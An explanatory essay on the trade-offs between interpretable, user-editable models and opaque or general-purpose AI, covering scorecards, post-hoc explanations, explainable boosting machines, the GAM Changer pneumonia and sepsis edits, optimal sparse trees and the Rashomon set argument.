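# Interpretable, User-Modifiable Models and General-Purpose Black-Box AI: What Is Traded Between Them

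## Readable models, opaque models and what is traded between them

A machine-learning model is a function whose parameters, or weights, are numbers that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes a new input and returns an output such as a risk score, a label or a piece of text. Some models are short enough to write on an index card. Others contain billions of weights, and nobody, including the engineers who trained them, can follow how a particular input leads to a particular output. Researchers in interpretable machine learning study what, if anything, people must give up to have a model they can read.

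A bank might score loan applicants with a simple scorecard. Everyone starts with 60 points. A missed payment in the past year takes off 15, debts above 40 per cent of income take off 20, and five years in the same job add 10. The bank lends to anyone with 50 points or more. An applicant with one missed payment, high debts and a steady job scores 35 and is refused, and she can check the sum herself.

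The card is an *interpretable-by-design* model, meaning that its builders constrained it in training so that a person can follow how specified parts of it produce the output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, adds that the right constraint depends on the field. For a table of loan applicants, it might be a limit on the number of terms. Models also differ in how much of them a person can follow. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* distinguishes models that a person can understand as a whole, such as a very short decision tree, models with readable parts, such as a regression with hundreds of coefficients, and models whose individual predictions a person can follow.

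A *black-box model* is a model that turns input into output in a way people cannot follow, even when they have its weights. The bank might replace its card with a random forest, a method that grows a hundred or so decision trees on varied versions of the data and combines their predictions by vote. The combined vote of a hundred trees is hard to follow, even though a single tree is easy to read. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F.

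A *general-purpose system* is a model meant for many tasks, today usually a large language model. A loan officer could paste an application into such a system and get back a recommendation with fluent reasons, but those reasons may not reflect how the system produced the recommendation. The same system could then draft the refusal letter and translate it, which no scorecard can do.

Finally, a model is *user-modifiable* if a user can change a chosen aspect of its behaviour by altering a readable part, and can know the effect in advance. Suppose the bank decides that its card deducts too much for high debts and cuts the deduction from 20 points to 5. Every applicant with high debts gains 15 points, and no other score changes. The applicant above moves from 35 to 50 and gets her loan. The bank can work out these changes before it lends anything.

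### Access, understanding and control

Discussions of opaque models often fail to distinguish between having the weights, understanding the computation and being able to change the behaviour predictably. Rudin defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or that a company keeps secret. These problems have different remedies. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret, but Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. They would then see, for instance, that the score ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which many judges may not know.

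Publication would help much less with a large neural network, where a single prediction can take millions of multiplications. Lack of access is only part of the difficulty, though Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, give it as the reason common language models resist interpretation. Anyone can download the weights of some language models, and researchers can run experiments on those that they cannot run on a hidden model. But reading the weights will not tell a loan officer why the system turned somebody down. Opacity also depends on the reader. A card that a credit analyst reads at a glance may mean nothing to the applicant, and Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, list technical illiteracy as a source of opacity, along with complexity and secrecy.

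Understanding a model does not guarantee control over it. The bank could drop its card and instead lend whenever most of the ten past borrowers most similar to the applicant had repaid. Showing the applicant those ten borrowers would completely explain her refusal, but this rule contains no number that the bank could lower to make debt count for less. The bank could delete old cases or redefine "similar", but it would have to rerun the rule to find out whom that affected.

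A builder can also control a model without understanding it. They can force its risk estimate never to fall as debts rise, all else equal, while the rest of the computation stays as hard to follow as before. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which presents a language model with a layer of named concepts inside it, makes the same distinction. It uses "interpretability" for finding the inputs, concepts and training data associated with an output, and "controllability" for changing the concepts while the model runs.

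### Explaining a model after training

A bank that prefers the random forest can still offer reasons. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, put the contrast this way: transparency concerns how a model functions, while post-hoc methods concern how it behaved and why. (Usage varies between fields. Gambhir and colleagues reserve "explainability" for connecting a model to scientific knowledge, whereas Rudin uses "explainable" for black boxes with post-hoc explanations attached.)

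The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The features with large coefficients are the explanation. Because the copies are a random sample, the explanation has its own sampling uncertainty, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out.

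SHAP divides the gap between the model's average output and this applicant's output among her features. Write v(J) for the average output when the features in a set J stay at her values and the others vary. With d features in all, feature j receives

$$\Phi_j=\sum_{J\subseteq[d]\setminus j}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup j)-v(J)\bigr).$$

Suppose there are only two features and the average approval score is 0.60. The average becomes 0.45 when debt is set to the applicant's value, 0.55 when the missed payment is set to hers, and 0.35 when both are. Adding debt first changes the score by −0.15 and adding it second changes it by −0.20, so debt receives the average, −0.175. The missed payment receives −0.075 by the same method, and the two add up to the whole gap of −0.25. On a points card, this calculation returns each item's points minus the average points for that item, so there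 is no sharp line between reading a model and explaining it afterwards.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should not rest on post-hoc explanations of black-box models. In her argument, usually cited from its 2019 publication, an explanation is a second model that should reproduce most of the first model's behaviour. If it matched the black box on every input, a bank could use the explanation instead, so a bank that still needs the black box must have an explanation that differs from it on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and an applicant who is refused cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong in her case.

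Matching a model's outputs is not enough to explain it, because two models can agree while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. An accurate explanation can also leave out too much to be useful. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, can look almost identical for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

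Rudin therefore concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are readable in the first place. This also assumes that readable models of similar accuracy exist. Rudin's evidence for that comes from structured data with meaningful features. In work on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set, and being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy further. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it, but interpretable models did just as well on the same data.

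The claim that explanations "must be wrong" is strongest against methods such as LIME, which build a second model to approximate the first. It is weaker against an explanation that reports a single fact, such as "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt", which can be exactly correct about a black box. Rudin instead objects to such statements because the smallest change that would reverse the decision for one person may not be the smallest for another.

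Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give an argument that applies even to explanations without errors. They start with every decision function the bank might plausibly be using that would refuse the applicant, then remove those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if, with positive probability, the remaining functions allow fewer patterns of decisions on a random sample of cases than the original set did. They prove that exact SHAP values are uninformative when the function could be a decision tree of any size, but informative when the tree has to be shallow. Counterfactual statements like the one about $1,000 are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative for functions whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. So an applicant with a flawless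 SHAP report can draw no sound conclusion about how the model treats other cases unless she also knows that the model is simple. This is a better argument than the one about imperfect copies, though it concerns tabular data and tests what a recipient can validly infer, which is a stricter test than whether the explanation helps at all.

### Accuracy first, and useful approximations

Breiman had argued for the opposite priority in 2001: "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". Breiman's goal was accurate information about the world, and he considered a readable model that predicts badly a poor source of it. One of his examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables for each, to predict who survived. Logistic regression, the standard readable method in medicine, was wrong for 17.4 per cent of patients, and a random forest was wrong for 12.3 per cent.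 Predicting that every patient survived would have been wrong for 20.6 per cent.

The regression's coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 were the important ones, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9 per cent, worse than the blanket guess. Breiman then scrambled each variable in the forest's test cases in turn and measured how much the error rose. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3 per cent. A doctor could have understood the regression and still picked the wrong variables. The sample is small, and the gap between the two methods amounts to about eight patients. The example also supports readable models a little, because the opaque model led Breiman to a more accurate readable one. A logistic regression on variable 12 alone had an error of 15.7 per cent, lower than with all 19 variables.

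Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, answers that Breiman was comparing forests with linear models and with trees that 1980s software had not properly optimised. When outcomes are noisy, many different models fit about equally well (the Rashomon set), and some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin counts loan decisions among these noisy problems in an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. But Rudin also grants that hugely complex networks dominate computer vision and language, where the input largely determines the right answer. The argument for the bank's card is therefore no reason to expect a readable model to match a large language model.

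Other critics accept that explanations are imperfect but deny that this matters so much. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, observes that scientists routinely use idealisations, deliberate distortions such as the frictionless plane, and that strict truth has never been the standard. For Sullivan, the task is to tell useful distortions from deceptive ones. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022) argues that LIME works much like an idealised scientific model.

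Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps. In another, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. But they also report that empty "placebo" explanations raised self-reported trust about as much as real ones, and that teams in one study did worse with explanations than without. The benefit seems to depend on what the user can check. A radiologist can compare the highlighted patch with the x-ray, but a refused applicant has little to check a list of reasons against.

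One can also trust an opaque model without explaining it. Doboszewski and Elder defend this for images of black holes, provided that other methods independently check the results. A lender's repayment records give it such a check, but only for the people it lent to, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Accuracy, transparency and control

Comparisons between readable and opaque models involve at least three quantities. The first is accuracy on a given task or, for a general-purpose system, capability, meaning the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them. The second is transparency, meaning how much of the path from input to output a particular person can follow. The third is control, meaning how precisely a user can change the model's behaviour and how well they can predict the effect.

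Transparency is easy to overrate, even in a simple model. *No silver bullet* argues that people who inspect a readable model to explain an outcome can include many conditions that the outcome did not need. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, show that accurate predictions and a faithful explanation of a model do not together establish how the phenomenon works. Knowing that a lender's model penalises high debts, for example, does not settle whether debts cause defaults.

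Since these quantities can change separately, "the trade-off" covers several questions. If the bank replaces its forest with a card, the question is how many more bad loans it makes, and the answer may be none. If it replaces a language model with the card, it loses the ability to do whole tasks, which a difference in loan accuracy hardly describes. If a developer builds readable concepts into a language model, the questions are how much capability the model loses and, separately, whether users can control it or only see inside it. Accuracy figures also leave out the resources needed to build a model. Rudin concedes that readable models can take more computation and expertise to build, so a bank without the right analysts may find the black box cheaper even where it predicts no better.

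## Additive models, scoring rules and small trees that users can edit

Most readable models for tabular data (one row per case, one column per feature) either add up points, as the bank's card does, or sort cases with a short series of questions. An *additive model* calculates a separate contribution from each input, or pair of inputs, and predicts from the sum. A scoring system such as the card is an additive model whose contributions are small whole numbers. A decision tree applies one question at a time and makes the same prediction for every case that reaches the same endpoint, or leaf. Doctors and data scientists have edited these kinds of models by hand, and the results depend a good deal on how an algorithm originally fitted the parts.

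### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that uses curves where the card uses points. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it computes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)\in S} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is 0 when p is 50 per cent and about −2.2 when p is 10 per cent. The intercept β₀ is the starting value for everyone. Each f_j is a *shape function*, a curve that gives one input's contribution at each of its values, and S is a short list of pairs of inputs whose joint effect the model includes. A doctor can see from the age curve, for example, that risk is flat up to age 50 and then climbs. The pair terms appear as heat maps. No term combines three or more inputs, which limits what the model can learn but keeps every part easy to draw.

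*InterpretML* (2019), which introduced the EBM, and *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describe how the fitting works. Every curve starts flat at zero. The algorithm takes the first feature, say age, and grows a shallow decision tree that uses age alone to predict the current errors, the gaps between the outcomes and the model's predictions. It multiplies the tree's output by a small learning rate and adds the result to the age curve. If the tree gives +0.3 to patients over 80 and the learning rate is 0.01, the curve rises by 0.003 over those ages. The algorithm then recomputes the errors and does the same for the next feature. It may cycle through all the features thousands of times. Because each tree uses a single feature, all the age trees add up to one curve.

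The EBM cycles through the features in a fixed order, whereas ordinary boosting picks whichever feature helps most at each step. Because the EBM also takes tiny steps, the order of the features hardly matters, and credit is spread among features that carry overlapping information. The software also repeats the fit on random resamples of the data and averages the results, which smooths the curves and gives them error bars. It chooses the pair terms last, ranking pairs of features by how well they explain the errors left by the single-feature curves. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* used typical settings of ten pair terms, a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 rounds.

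Users who edit a curve need to know where its zero is set. Adding 1 to the age curve and subtracting 1 from the intercept would change no prediction, so the curve's height has no meaning until someone chooses a zero. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains that the usual choice is to shift each curve so that its population average is zero and move the difference into the intercept. A positive contribution then means higher risk than average.

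Some newer models allow more than one curve per feature. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) fits several curves for the same feature and uses the values of other features to determine which one applies. Such a model could have one age curve for smokers and another for non-smokers, but users would have more curves to read.

### Scoring systems and small trees

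A scoring system looks simpler than an EBM but is harder to fit well, because it may contain only a few features and their points must be whole numbers. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, look for the points w and starting value w₀ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\bigl(1+\exp(-y_i(w^\top x_i+w_0))\bigr),$$

where x_i lists the features of case i, and y_i is +1 if the outcome occurred and −1 if it did not. A case adds little to this sum when the score points firmly in the right direction and a lot when it points firmly in the wrong one. Each feature's points must be an integer, for example from −5 to 5, and at most k features may have any points at all.

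With 50 candidate features and room for five, there are about 2.1 million ways to choose the features and 100,000 ways to give each choice non-zero points, which makes more than 200 billion possible cards. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. A simpler method is to fit a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks its coefficients and then round them, but rounding can badly distort the model. Liu and colleagues give an example with the coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes three features and gives the first the same weight as the third.

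Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, search directly over scorecards with whole-number points and can prove that the result is the best possible. They worked with Massachusetts General Hospital to build a seizure-risk score for intensive care using this method. The search becomes very slow when there are many features, and Liu and colleagues give up that proof for speed. Their algorithm first finds good small sets of features with decimal coefficients, then multiplies those coefficients by various factors before rounding them one at a time. It finishes within minutes and returns many scorecards of similar quality.

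Two of their cards estimate the risk that a breast lesion is malignant. On test data the first has an AUC of 0.853 and the second 0.859, where AUC is the chance that a card ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. But the cards can give the same patient different risks. For example, a 40-year-old whose lesion has an irregular shape and neither of the margin types on the cards scores 4 points on both, which means a 64.8 per cent risk on the first card and 57.9 per cent on the second. Since the AUCs hardly differ, a hospital can choose between the cards on medical grounds.

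For decision trees, Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, minimise

$$R=\ell+\lambda H,$$

where ℓ is the error, H is the number of leaves and λ is the price of a leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to cut the error by more than one percentage point to be worth adding. Most software since the 1980s has grown trees greedily: it picks the best first question, then the best next question in each branch, and never revisits an earlier choice. This can miss a question that looks useless alone but separates the cases well when combined with another. On a standard test problem called Monk 2, the greedy method produces a tree with 16 leaves while an optimal tree needs only nine, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows.

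Finding the optimal tree is also NP-hard, and the number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth. Lin and colleagues avoid checking most of them by calculating how low an unfinished tree's R could still go. Suppose that the best tree found so far has R = 0.20, and that the finished leaves of a half-built tree with four leaves already misclassify 17 per cent of all cases. However the tree grows, its R cannot fall below 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21, so the algorithm discards it and every tree that extends it. In 2021 such methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues found in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) that the full search matters mostly near the top of the tree. Their algorithm chooses splits greedily near the leaves, which makes it orders of magnitude faster with a negligible loss in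 performance.

### One edit, worked through

Suppose a hospital uses an additive model to predict whether pneumonia patients will die. The intercept is −2.2. One patient's age adds 0.8, her fast breathing adds 0.5, and her asthma subtracts 0.4. The total is −1.3, and 1/(1 + e^1.3) gives a risk of about 21 per cent. A doctor who distrusts the asthma term sets it to 0, which raises the total to −0.9 and the risk to about 29 per cent.

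The doctor can know the effect on every other patient before she makes the change. Each patient with asthma has their odds of dying multiplied by e^0.4, or about 1.5, whatever their other features. The change in probability depends on where they start, so a patient at 5 per cent moves to about 7 per cent. If the curves average zero and one patient in ten has asthma, those without it carry a contribution of about +0.04, which also disappears when the doctor deletes the whole term. The average log-odds across patients therefore stays the same. (The average probability can shift slightly, because the conversion from log-odds to probability is not a straight line.)

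A scoring system works the same way, with points in place of decimals. The effect of editing a tree is harder to predict. If the doctor raises the age threshold in the first question from 65 to 70, patients between those ages go down a different branch, where different questions determine their predicted risk. She can trace each patient's new path, but no single number describes the edit's effect on all of them.

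### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

The asthma term comes from a real case, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which linked a history of asthma to a *lower* risk of death.

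The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used these predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from the neural networks, such as retraining them without that feature. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The researchers instead used logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but which they could correct by changing one coefficient.

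Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to one of the project's data sets, which covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each. Of these patients, 10.9 per cent had died. The model had 46 curves and ten pair terms, and its AUC on 4,352 test patients was 0.858, or 0.854 without the pair terms. Boosted trees scored 0.849, a random forest 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843. The readable model therefore did at least as well as the opaque methods tested, though the differences are small. The comparison leaves out the neural networks, which had beaten logistic regression on this data set by about 0.02 and so were probably about level with the additive model.

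It also revealed two effects that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Like asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports similar effects in pneumonia records from 1989. A history of asthma was associated with 20 per cent lower odds of death, chronic lung disease with 18 per cent lower odds and chest pain with more than 30 per cent lower odds. The effects did not depend on the type of model, so an opaque model trained on such records would probably learn them too, without anyone being able to see them.

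### Editing curves with GAM Changer

Caruana and colleagues suggested that experts could delete or redraw such terms. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a browser tool for making such edits to generalised additive models (GAMs). It displays one curve at a time. The user selects a stretch of the curve and can drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, flatten it to the value at either end, or set it to zero. The user can also force the stretch to rise or fall throughout, in which case the tool finds the closest curve that never reverses direction, giving more weight to values that many patients have.

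Other panels show how each edit changes accuracy, both overall and among the patients it affects, and which other features are unusually common in that group. The tool logs each edit with a note, and users can undo any edit.

Two physicians on the research team used GAM Changer on medical models. One of them edited a model that predicted which of 26,564 children in a large hospital's records had received treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's temperature curve peaked at about 96°F, but 96°F has no physiological reason to be more dangerous than 95°F, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors were waiting to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. The physician levelled the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were.

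For breathing rate, the physician made the curve rise steadily above the normal range but kept a long plateau. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe at the rates in that plateau and rarely need sepsis treatment, and a straight line would have erased that information. Very low blood pressure readings were rare and probably often errors, but the physician raised their risk score anyway because a false alarm seemed better than a missed case of sepsis.

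The team also edited the pneumonia model. They deleted the asthma term, smoothed a sudden jump in risk between the ages of 86 and 87, and raised the risk for patients over 100, whom the model had rated about as safe as patients 30 years younger. The edit for the oldest patients lowered accuracy by 0.0004, because the model now classed two survivors among the tool's 5,000 patients as deaths. The edit affected only 28 patients, so it could hardly have changed overall accuracy, but two errors are 7 per cent of that group. The 5,000 patients also came from the training data. Wang and colleagues accept that overall accuracy is insensitive to small edits, and they argue that an edited model should be judged by how it performs in use. They planned to study the sepsis model in a large hospital.

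### When an edit costs more

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which expert changes had a measurable cost. An offshore wind farm can earn or save money by departing from its scheduled output when the grid has too much or too little power. The researchers trained an opaque controller to do this by trial and error in a simulation, then fitted an EBM to copy its decisions. They then asked which of the EBM's terms an expert could justify to the grid operator.

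One term pushed output further in whichever direction the farm had already strayed from its schedule. That makes sense when the farm is deliberately holding back power, but not when the wind forecast was wrong. The researchers replaced it with a pair term that takes the forecast error into account. With this and other changes, the expert version matched the opaque controller less closely (R² fell from 0.61 to 0.57), and the average cost per megawatt in each 15-minute period rose from €0.36 to €0.63. With no control at all the cost was €3.22, so the changes gave up about 9 per cent of the saving. A grid operator might well accept that for a controller whose every term an expert can defend. However, the figures come from a simulation based on Belgian data, and no real farm has used the controller.

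### How far the control goes

Deleting a term does not always delete its effect. Suppose the hospital's model also records whether patients use an inhaler, as nearly all of those with asthma do. Because the fitting procedure divides an effect among overlapping features, it might assign −0.2 to asthma and −0.2 to the inhaler. Deleting the asthma term then removes only half of the effect. If the doctor refits the model without asthma, the inhaler term can take on nearly the whole −0.4, which returns her patient's prediction to about 21 per cent. She can find the inhaler in GAM Changer's panel of related features, but she still has to decide how much of its contribution is due to asthma.

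An edit can also spoil a model's calibration, meaning the match between predicted risks and actual rates. If 21 per cent of the patients like hers in the hospital's records died, a prediction of 29 per cent is too high by that standard. The doctor may still want the higher figure. Caruana (2022), in slides for a talk, calls the unedited pneumonia model good for health insurers, who need to know how many patients will die under current care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. To decide on treatment, the doctor needs to know what would happen to asthmatic patients *without* intensive care, and the records contain few who went without it.

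Setting the value for asthma to zero removes a known danger, but zero is a guess. It treats asthma as irrelevant, whereas Caruana and colleagues believe that asthmatic patients outside hospital are at much higher risk than others. Checking accuracy on the same records cannot show whether the right value is 0, +0.3 or +1.

Experts can also disagree about what needs fixing. Wang and colleagues had seven data scientists try GAM Changer on a loan repayment model. The model's curve for debt-to-income ratio rose between 0 and 3 per cent, so it rated applicants with almost no debt as slightly riskier than those with a little. Five participants found this plausible, since people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. Two of those five raised the score for low debt anyway, one because lenders prefer a curve that moves in one direction and the other because a model should not penalise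 people for having no debt. Another left the pattern in place, and one wanted to consult finance experts first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

People without much expertise can make a model less accurate by editing it. In *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), 43 people recruited at a university worked with decision trees that predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease. Trees that participants could only read were right 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.8 per cent for those they edited by hand and 69.9 per cent for those they edited with an algorithm's suggestions. The experiment's design partly explains this result, because the researchers gave participants background rules drawn from different data than the models had learned from. On data that matched those rules, the hand-edited models averaged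 71.4 per cent and the unedited ones 49.5 per cent, though the overall difference between conditions was not statistically significant. The trees were also stand-ins for a neural network, so the experiment did not test readable models alone. Editing moved the models towards what the participants believed, which helps only if those beliefs fit the cases the model will be used on.

Even a well-founded edit can remove useful information. In intensive care records, Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death rises with creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, up to about 3.5 mg/dL and then falls. The fall coincides with greater use of dialysis, so patients below that level might benefit from it too. A doctor who forces the curve to keep rising gets a safer model for deciding who needs care, but she also removes the evidence of this possible benefit, so it is worth keeping the original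 model as well.

Users can also choose among models that already fit the data instead of editing one by hand. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) reports a 2026 keynote in which Rudin proposed that algorithms should return every sufficiently good model, not just one. Users could then filter this Rashomon set, for example by keeping only trees in which risk never falls with age. Unlike a hand edit, this guarantees that the final model fits the data nearly as well as the best one. It helps less with asthma, where the recorded outcomes are misleading, so a model can fit them closely and still be dangerous.

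### Too many terms to read

All of this assumes that somebody has read the model. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022), two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed an EBM that predicted which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. They spent four hours on its 85 terms, or about three minutes each, and removed 18. Five of those involved a blood-clotting test that the hospital had begun to measure differently, so the old pattern no longer applied and the team had to find each affected term.

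The physicians also removed all five pair terms, the most important terms in the model, because they could not work out what the combinations meant clinically. The AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680. But a version with all 80 single curves and no pair terms had already scored 0.681, so the gain probably came from dropping the pairs, with the physicians' other 13 removals making little difference to accuracy.

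The readers were less certain than the result suggests. They found problems in 33 terms but kept 15 of them, and Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have made different choices. The physicians tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence. When a curve was hard to interpret, they were more inclined to trust that the algorithm had found something real, so they may have given less scrutiny to the terms that needed it most.

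Larger models make such a review impractical. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of hospital readmission with 4,456 terms. At three minutes per term, a doctor would need about 220 hours to read it. They instead sort the terms by how much each contributes to one patient's score, and a doctor can learn a lot from the top few, such as 19 hospital stays in the past year. This explains a single prediction, but a harmful term that seldom ranks near the top for any patient could go unexamined for years.

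## How much accuracy readable models lose on tabular data

A doctor may choose an opaque model over one she can read and edit if the opaque model identifies more of the patients who will die. Rudin argues that this trade-off is unnecessary for most problems with tabular data, because an equally accurate readable model probably exists. The theory behind this claim helps explain why it often holds, but doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for a particular data set. The best opaque models have also improved since Rudin's group made its comparisons, and some recent benchmarks find them more accurate than readable ones.

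### The Rashomon set

Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this effect after *Rashomon*, a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, turn the effect into a quantity. Take a class of models F, such as all decision trees of depth seven. Let L̂(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data, and let f̂ be the model with the lowest loss. The *Rashomon set* is

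$$\hat R(F,\theta)=\{f\in F:\hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\},$$

where θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best tree misclassifies 20 per cent of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21 per cent. The *Rashomon ratio* is the fraction of all the models in F that belong to the set.

A large set is useful because it may include simple models. Suppose a class of complex models contains a smaller class of simple ones, as the class of forests contains single trees. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that if at least one simple model has a true loss within γ of the best complex model's, then the lowest training loss among the simple models is at most γ above the best complex model's true loss, plus a sampling error term that shrinks as the data grow.

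To show how large the set needs to be, they treat the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If 0.0053 per cent of the complex models are good and there are 100,000 simple models, the sample will contain about five good ones on average, and the guarantee holds with a probability of about 99 per cent. They admit that the random sample is artificial. A more realistic version of the theorem assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that similar models have similar losses. The conclusion follows largely from these assumptions, since a scorecard close to a good forest will predict about as well.

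They also tested the idea on 38 public data sets, running five algorithms on each, from logistic regression to boosted trees. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling trees of depth seven, with θ set to five percentage points. Wherever the ratio was relatively large, the five algorithms differed in accuracy by no more than about five points. Where it was small, their accuracies were sometimes similar and sometimes far apart. The practical advice is to run several algorithms and, if their accuracies are similar, to spend the extra effort on finding a simple model.

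This evidence is weaker than it may sound. Even the "large" ratios were about 10⁻³⁷ per cent, so the random-sample theorem gives its 99 per cent guarantee only if there are more than 10³⁹ simple models. The case therefore depends on the observed correlation. Five percentage points is also a generous margin, because a bank that misjudges 15 per cent of applicants instead of 10 per cent makes 50 per cent more mistakes.

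### How noise could favour simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why large Rashomon sets should be common in medicine, lending and criminal justice. In these fields, two people with identical records can have different outcomes, for example because one finds a job.

Noise makes a model's measured error less reliable. If a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and chance then flips 20 per cent of the outcomes, its error rate rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 per cent. The variance of its loss on a single case rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.19.

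Next, a higher variance allows a wider gap between a model's error in training and its error on new cases. Semenova and Chen's team prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set R of truly good models satisfies

$$L(f)-\hat L(f)\le\frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}}.$$

Here L(f) is the true error, n is the number of training cases and σ² is the largest variance among the good models. If σ² rises from 0.09 to 0.19, the second term grows by about 46 per cent.

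The analyst then notices the gap through cross-validation (repeatedly holding back part of the data for testing) and switches to simpler models. The researchers simulated this on four real data sets. As they flipped more labels, cross-validation selected shallower decision trees and boosted models with fewer trees.

Finally, simpler classes of models contain a larger share of good models. Allowing deeper trees adds bad trees much faster than good ones. The researchers proved this for full decision trees under certain conditions, such as having several features that predict badly, and observed the same pattern for trees and linear models on 19 data sets. With so many good models to choose from, the analyst may find one that is simpler still.

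In a more direct test, they flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 data sets and counted the trees in each Rashomon set. The number rose with noise on average. But the 2022 paper by Semenova and colleagues had already shown that random flipping does not necessarily enlarge the set, and had found large sets in both clean and noisy data. Randomly flipping a fraction ρ of the labels multiplies the difference between any two models' error rates by 1 − 2ρ, so no model leaves the set, and new ones join only if they were already just outside the margin.

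### What the noise argument leaves open

Simplifying a model does not always make it readable. An analyst who responds to noise by using 200 boosted trees instead of 1,000 still has a model that nobody can follow. The fourth step also concerns the share of good models *within* a class, so it does not establish that the best scorecard is as accurate as the best forest. The analyst still has to check that on held-out data.

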